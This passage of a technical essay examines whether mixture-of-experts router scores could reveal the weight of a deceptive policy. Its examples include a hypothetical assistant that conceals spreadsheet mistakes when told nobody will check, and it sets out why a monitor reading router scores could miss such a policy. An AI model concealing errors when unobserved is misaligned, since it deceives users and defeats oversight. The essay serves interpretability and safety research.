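The gain came from the variety of text in the larger set, not from its more precise estimate of how busy each expert is. When the researchers computed the counts from a random sample of tokens, drawn from the whole batch but only as large as a micro-batch, perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with the full batch. Cutting the penalty's weight to an eighth did not match this, leaving perplexity at 8.159.

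The two kinds of balancing also produced different experts. With micro-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on the code or mathematics text, whereas many exceeded 0.2 on mathematics with global balancing. Global balancing also gave the selected experts a higher total score in every layer. Qiu and colleagues reason that higher scores suggest routing follows the prediction task more closely, because only the next-token loss pushes the scores apart, while the auxiliary loss and the z-loss push them towards uniformity.

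The timing of the change also mattered. In a longer run, perplexity was 7.383 with micro-batch balancing throughout and 7.199 with global balancing throughout. Switching from micro-batch to global balancing after a tenth of the training gave 7.283, just over half of the improvement from using global balancing throughout. A balancing rule can thus still affect a router's scores at the end of training, even if developers dropped it long before.

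### How much the routes reveal about domain

Hou and Yurtsever tested more directly how balancing affects the information in the routes. They continued training the released OLMoE model on computer code with different balancing methods, in some runs after further training on a general mixture of text. They then ran each model on 256 passages from each of seven domains and calculated the mutual information between the domain and the selected expert. This measure is zero if all domains use the experts in the same proportions and would reach 1.95 if the selected expert always revealed the domain.

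The table gives the average over layers. The second column is for models trained only on the general mixture, and the last two are for models after training on code. The auxiliary loss has $\alpha = 0.01$.

| Balancing method | General mixture | Code only | General mixture, then code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.146 | 0.137 | 0.143 |
| Auxiliary loss | 0.135 | 0.110 | 0.114 |
| Bias | 0.145 | 0.074 | 0.077 |
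| Bias, removed for the test | 0.147 | 0.110 | 0.125 |

The researchers also raised $\alpha$ to 0.08 and then 0.4. Each increase made the load more even and the routes less informative about the domain, both on the general mixture and after training on code. At 0.4, the auxiliary loss left the routes less informative than the bias did, but the load was still less even than with the bias.

The bias removes almost no information on the general mixture, but about half of it on code alone. Training on one domain is the extreme case of the 80:20 example, because all the tokens belong to the same component and balancing still spreads them over 64 experts. When the researchers set the bias to zero, they recovered more than half of the lost information. The rest of the loss was built into the model's weights. The router's scores had kept much of their sensitivity to domain, which supports treating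 the unbiased score as the better candidate for a probability.

Removing the bias also improved prediction in the models trained only on code. Perplexity fell from 2.19 to 2.17 on code and from 7.36 to 7.17 on general text. The experts evidently worked better on the tokens they received under the unbiased scores.

These results come from a single model, which its original developers had already trained with an auxiliary loss, so even the runs without balancing started from a balanced router. The measure also concerns which experts run and does not test whether a score of 0.3 means 30%. Still, the effect of $\alpha$ is hard to reconcile with the fifth condition, because a stronger penalty changes how much can be inferred about the text from the routes without adding any evidence about the text.

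### Directions that all tokens share

Balancing may also affect which features of the text can influence the router at all. Wang and colleagues, whose study of routing geometry explained specialisation by the similarity of token vectors, prove a result about this in their Proposition 2. They write each token's vector as $x_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where $\mu$ is the same for every token and the remainders $\xi_t$ average zero. They replace the auxiliary loss with a simpler one, the squared distance between the average scores and a uniform distribution, and assume that the logits are small. The softmax is then nearly linear, and the average score of expert $i$ is

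$$\bar p_i \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N} \Big( w_i \cdot \mu - \frac{1}{N} \sum_j w_j \cdot \mu \Big) .$$

The remainders average to zero, so the average scores are equal only if $w_i \cdot \mu$ is the same for every expert. The shared direction then adds the same number to every logit, and the softmax cancels it.

Suppose there are two experts, and the shared direction adds 0.4 more to the first logit than to the second. The average scores are then about 0.6 and 0.4. A perfectly balanced router has to reduce the 0.4 difference in logits to zero, and the strength of the shared component then no longer affects the scores.

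Wang and colleagues expect only part of this effect in real models, because the next-token loss opposes it. If the router has an added constant for each expert, the constants could cancel the imbalance instead and leave the router sensitive to changes in $\mu$.

They looked for the effect in 16 web texts. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with an auxiliary loss, the vectors of the tokens in a text become more alike in later layers, but the router's outputs do not to the same degree. The router's weight vectors also respond less to the main shared direction than to the next two. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, also trained with the loss, shows a similar pattern, but Trinity Mini and Moonlight, trained without the loss, do not.

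This comparison supports the proposition but isn't conclusive. Moonlight is a useful comparison because it has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but its developers also used a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters. Trinity Mini's developers did too, and that model's token vectors don't become more alike with depth, so its router has less to suppress. Isolating the cause would require two training runs that differed only in the auxiliary loss.

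Proposition 2 may also apply to dispositions, such as a willingness to mislead, although it doesn't explicitly cover them and nobody seems to have tested this. If a model represented a disposition in the same way at every token of a text, that representation would be part of the shared direction $\mu$ for that text. Balancing would then push the router to become insensitive to the disposition, but the router could still respond to anything that varies from token to token, such as punctuation and word endings.

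The scope of this inference depends on which text the developers balance over. If they balance each sequence separately, the balancing gradient discourages the scores from depending on anything constant within a text, including a disposition that is present in one text and absent from the next. If they balance over the whole corpus, it discourages dependence only on what nearly all the text has in common, so a disposition that differs between texts could still influence the scores. Bias-based balancing alone puts no such gradient on the router's weights.

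## Whether a router could show the weight of a deceptive component

Even a router that stayed sensitive to a disposition would have to express it as the right number. The number safety researchers would like to have is the weight $w$ of a deceptive component in a mixture model of an AI's behaviour:

$$P(s) = (1-w)\,P_H(s) + w\,P_D(s) .$$

Here $s$ is a whole text, $P_H$ is its probability under an honest policy, and $P_D$ is its probability under a deceptive one. Once the model has processed the text $s$, Bayes' rule changes the weight to

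$$w(s) = \frac{w\,P_D(s)}{(1-w)\,P_H(s) + w\,P_D(s)} .$$

Suppose an assistant sometimes makes mistakes in spreadsheets, and the honest and deceptive policies both normally conceal 0.1% of them. If a user mentions that nobody will check the work, the honest policy still conceals 0.1%, but the deceptive policy conceals 90%. With a weight of $w = 0.03$ on the deceptive policy, the chance that the assistant conceals a mistake after such a message is 0.97 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.9, or about 2.8%. The weight on the deceptive policy then rises to 0.965 if the assistant conceals the mistake and falls to 0.003 if it reports it.

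If both policies assign the user's message the same probability, the message raises the risk of concealment 28-fold but leaves the weight $w$ at 0.03. A monitor that read $w$ perfectly would therefore detect no change when the trigger appeared, and a rise only after the assistant had acted.

### Published versions of the mixture

Wolf and colleagues apply the same formula to whole texts, with an ill-behaved component in place of the deceptive one. If that component's log odds start at −18, its weight starts at about one in 66 million. If each sentence typical of the component then adds 6 to the log odds, its weight reaches one half after three such sentences. The starting value of −18 and the increase of 6 are both within the ranges the researchers consider possible for Llama models.

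Wolf and colleagues made these estimates by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and using it as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component, because they saw no natural way to extract the true components. The weight they estimated describes the model's output distribution, not a component found inside the model. Their theorems require the ill-behaved component to behave badly on average after every prompt. A deceptive component that behaves well under supervision doesn't meet this requirement, although Bayes' rule still applies to it.

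The output distribution may not determine $w$ either. Suppose a model conceals 9% of its mistakes, and an honest policy would conceal none. The deceptive policy could have a weight of 0.1 and conceal 90% of mistakes, or a weight of 0.3 and conceal 30%. Or a single policy could conceal 9% at random. The prediction for one mistake is the same in all three cases, but the chance of concealing two mistakes in one text is 8.1%, 2.7% and 0.8% respectively. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) note that, in general, different posteriors can produce identical predictions, and they use long generated sequences to tell them apart.

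*The Persona Selection Model* comes closer to a claim about the network's internals. It cites experiments in which researchers made the assistant display traits such as secrecy or sarcasm by injecting features for those traits into the model's activations. But it doesn't identify the weight of a persona with any particular number in the network. It also leaves open whether personas explain all of a model's behaviour. If some agency outside the assistant persona were playing the assistant for its own ends, the deceptive aim would not belong to any persona, and a posterior over personas would miss it.

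Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted an explicit formula for the weight of a persona. They gave models up to 128 examples of answers typical of, say, a psychopathic or narcissistic persona. They also steered the models, which means adding a vector to the residual stream that pushes behaviour towards the persona. Their formula is

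$$\log \frac{w}{1-w} = b + \gamma N^{q} + a\,m ,$$

where $b$ is the prior log odds, $N$ is the number of examples, and $m$ is the strength of the steering. The exponent $q$ is below one, so later examples count for less than earlier ones, whereas under exact Bayesian updating equally informative examples would count equally. If $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the persona reaches even odds after 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to four.

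The formula predicted the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B with an average correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. However, Bigelow and colleagues infer $w$ from outputs, by assuming that the probability of a persona-typical answer equals the belief in the persona. Their paper leaves open how the network stores and updates this belief. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fits a related law with explicit priors. The law accurately predicted when examples in a prompt would bring back behaviours that post-training had suppressed.

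*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model's surprise at text written in the voice of a role. Without the matching role prompt, surprise starts high and falls over several dozen tokens. With the prompt, it is low from the start. The paper tentatively interprets the fall as a posterior moving from the assistant to the role. This is plausible, but surprise would also fall as the model picked up the text's topic and vocabulary.

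All these accounts assume that the components stay fixed while their weights change, but further training may change the components too. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer questionnaires while playing 100 different personas. The share of GPT-4o's answers at the ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. Models trained on insecure code also answered less consistently when playing the same persona repeatedly. If training can damage the personas, worse behaviour need not mean that a bad persona has gained weight.

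### From a true posterior to an ordinary router

The Bayesian reading is true of a system with two complete networks, H and D, each holding one policy. Like Branch-Train-Merge, the system uses Bayes' rule to compute one weight per network for the whole text, then averages the networks' predictions using those weights. A weight of 0.03 on D is the probability of the deceptive policy. Changing this system one feature at a time turns it into an ordinary mixture-of-experts model.

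A trained gate could replace the Bayesian calculation and score both networks afresh for each token. Where the policies disagree, the score can still equal $w$. If 2.8% of unchecked mistakes in the training texts lead to concealment, only a score of 0.03 on D predicts that rate. After an earlier concealment in the same text, the rate is 87%, and a gate with access to the history would learn a score of 0.965. But the two policies agree on most tokens, and training gives the gate no signal there, so its score on those tokens could be anything and doesn't measure $w$.

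Suppose H and D each have 20 layers, and a separate gate in each layer chooses between H's version of the layer and D's. If every gate gives D a score of 0.03 and the choices are independent, the chance of using H throughout is $0.97^{20}$, or 54%, and the chance of using D throughout is about $3 \times 10^{-31}$. Nearly all the remaining 46% belongs to hybrids, which may follow neither policy. Each score is therefore the probability of using D's version of one layer. If all the layers had to share a single choice, the score would again be the probability of using D as a whole.

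**Averaging vectors.** Suppose the policies differ only in the last layer, which averages the experts' output vectors and therefore pools their predictions geometrically. A score of 0.03 on D would produce concealment in only 0.13% of cases, and training would have to raise the score to about 0.37 to match the true rate of 2.8%. After one concealment, the required score is 0.966, almost the same as the true weight of 0.965. No constant correction would therefore turn scores into weights, because the score is whatever value gives the right output for these particular experts.

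In a transformer, both experts receive vectors from the same attention layers, and those layers can carry part of a policy. They might detect that nobody is checking and write a signal into the residual stream that makes the model conceal mistakes even when the router picks expert H. D's score would then measure only how much the layer uses D's feed-forward network, and it could be zero while the model behaved deceptively.

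When experts are learned rather than assigned roles, there may be no expert D. Several experts could share the deceptive policy, and each could also handle unrelated text. The router's score measures how strongly a token's vector matches the directions to which the router responds, and it may be a poor guide to which expert would help. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* examined three layers of Qwen3-30B and found that, on tokens it classes as fragile, the router's top choice did little or no better than a uniform choice in any of them. It also found large differences between models, with OLMoE's router doing better throughout.

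If 3% of the training text follows the deceptive policy, load balancing fills most of the deceptive expert's quota with honest text, much as it sent code to the poetry expert. The router's score for that expert then partly reflects the quota.

### Correlation, influence and probability

After these changes, a score might still have a more limited use for a safety researcher, even if it isn't the probability of a deceptive policy. It could correlate with deceptive behaviour, or changing it could change that behaviour. For example, if Ben's bicycle is usually in the hall when he cooks, seeing it there is evidence that he is cooking, although moving it won't change the soup. Adding salt will, but the amount of salt is not the probability that Ben is cooking.

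Correlation is the easiest of these claims to establish. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) finds that mixture-of-experts models encode different features of users' personas through different routing. The study examined one layer in each of three models, chosen by how much its routing differed. The method also required labeling individual tokens, although a persona is a property of a whole response. The result supports a link between routing and persona, but it doesn't show that any router score is the weight of a persona.

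As with domains, a score that correlates with deception can still be evidence of it. Suppose an expert's score exceeds 0.3 in 60% of deceptive texts and 10% of honest ones. A high score then multiplies the odds of deception by six. If one text in 1,000 is deceptive, the observer's posterior probability of deception after a high score is about 0.6%, far below the score itself.

Measuring a component's influence requires an intervention. In the steering experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, for example, changing the steering strength changes the log odds of a persona predictably. The strength can be negative or greater than one, so it is clearly not a probability. A gate score is easier to mistake for a probability because it always lies between zero and one.

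Some studies, such as *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), link particular experts to safety-related behaviour. These links are evidence of correlation and, where researchers changed the experts or their scores, of influence. To support the claim that a router score is a posterior probability, a study would also have to show that the score had the right value and changed by the right amount as evidence arrived.

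### Low scores and models without routers

A true upper bound on $w$ would be very useful because, in the spreadsheet example, the chance of concealment can never exceed $0.001\,(1-w) + w$, however the deceptive policy responds to the trigger. A low score on a suspect expert doesn't provide such a bound, because the deceptive policy might depend on shared attention layers or on ten experts that each have a small score. The policy might also need the suspect expert only when it conceals something, so the score would stay near zero until then even if $w$ had been 0.03 all along.

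Further training could also lower the score without removing the policy. The router and the experts have separate parameters, so a model can learn to use an expert less while the expert stays the same. If an unusual prompt later sent tokens to that expert, the expert's old behaviour could return. To find out whether training had removed the policy, a developer would have to test the model in many situations, including ones where the router is likely to choose that expert.

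A behavioural mixture doesn't need a gate. Bigelow and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues both obtained their results with dense models, which run the same feed-forward network for every token. The mixture's weights can be implicit in the residual stream. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained transformers on sequences from a process with hidden states, for which the correct posterior over those states is known. A linear map from the residual stream recovered the posterior, including its fractal pattern.

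A model with routers may store such information in the residual stream too. Costa and Vicente studied personas in Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, by recording the residual stream after each of its 94 layers. After the model was trained on insecure code, the vectors for different personas varied along fewer directions, especially in the last layers. Costa and Vicente found this change without using the router scores. Their result doesn't rule out a similar change in the routing, but it suggests that the router is not the obvious place to look first.

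### A test with a planted weight

Researchers could test the Bayesian reading directly by training a model on texts from two known policies in known proportions. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) provides a template. In one task, a hidden rule maps each of 16 symbols to another. Half the time the rule shifts every symbol by the same amount, and otherwise it is an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. After two examples that fit a shift, the posterior probability of a shift is 0.938, and after three it is 0.995. The researchers can therefore compare a transformer's predictions with the exact Bayesian answer.

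A version for deception could use a harmless copying game. Each item in a text shows a word and a label, "checked" or "unchecked", and the reply should repeat the word. The honest policy gets 5% of items wrong. The deceptive policy gets 5% of checked items and 60% of unchecked items wrong. Each text follows one policy throughout, and a random 5% of texts follow the deceptive one. The labels are random and don't depend on the policy.

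Each error on an unchecked item multiplies the odds of the deceptive policy by 12, and each correct reply multiplies them by 0.42. Checked items leave the odds unchanged. The table lists the correct weight after each of several histories and the error rate a perfect predictor would assign to the next unchecked item.

| Unchecked items so far | Weight on deceptive policy | Expected error rate |
|---|---|---|
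| None | 0.050 | 7.8% |
| One correct | 0.022 | 6.2% |
| One error | 0.387 | 26.3% |
| One error, one correct | 0.210 | 16.6% |
| Two errors | 0.883 | 53.6% |

The researchers should first check that the trained model behaves like the mixture. If the model gives an error on the next unchecked item a probability of $p$, its outputs imply a weight of

$$\hat w = \frac{p - 0.05}{0.60 - 0.05} .$$

Dalal and colleagues use a formula of the same form. In their experiments, small transformers estimated the posterior almost perfectly for rules that depended only on matching symbols, but failed when the rule required arithmetic on symbols whose meanings changed from text to text. Making the model 112 times larger did not help. Checking the model's outputs matters because if they don't follow the posterior, a mismatch between the posterior and the router scores reveals little about the router. The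 copying game avoids arithmetic for this reason.

The next step is to train several models on the same texts: an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, one without load balancing, a dense model, and a control with two complete experts and an explicit Bayesian weight. For each model with a router, the researchers would pick the expert whose score best tracks the correct weight on one set of texts, then test that expert on another set. The second set is essential because a model can have many experts (OLMoE has 1,024 across its layers), and some of their scores would track the correct weight on the first set by chance.

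If the score equals the weight, it should pass the updating test on the new texts and also match the correct weight. An expert that only detects the label "unchecked" would fail, even if its score correlated strongly with errors. Changing the planted weight provides another check. Training with the deceptive policy in 20% of texts instead of 5% should raise the score's log odds by 1.56 after every history.

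The researchers could then test whether the score affects the model's output by copying it from a text with one error into a text with no history. If the model uses the score as its weight, the expected error rate should rise from 7.8% to 26.3%. A smaller rise would suggest that the model also represents the weight elsewhere. The researchers could also compare the router scores with a linear map trained to recover $w$ from the residual stream. If the map recovered $w$ but no router score did, the model would contain the posterior but would not express it as a gate score.

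The method of Aswadi and colleagues can measure $w$ without a router or a known error rate. It samples many continuations from the model and infers the hidden policy from each completed text. The two policies are easy to tell apart with 50 further unchecked items, because the honest one would make about 2.5 errors and the deceptive one about 30. After one initial error, about 38.7% of the continuations should be deceptive. The method works equally well for dense models, and its estimate could be the standard for judging router scores in models where nobody planted the weight. However, the continuations must include situations in which the policies differ, and for a real deceptive policy those situations may be unknown.

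A small model trained from scratch could show that a router can carry a hypothesis weight, but not that routers in large language models do. To test that, researchers would have to fine-tune an existing mixture-of-experts model on the copying game, which raises two difficulties. First, Dalal and colleagues found that the predictions of leading language models on their tasks moved in the right direction but were roughly 55 times less accurate than those of their small trained transformer, although they could measure the large models only crudely. Second, fine-tuning might change the policies as well as their weights. In Costa and Vicente's experiments, even training on secure code reduced the consistency of persona answers by 60% on average. Researchers would therefore need to measure each policy's error rate after fine-tuning rather than assume it was still 5% or 60%.
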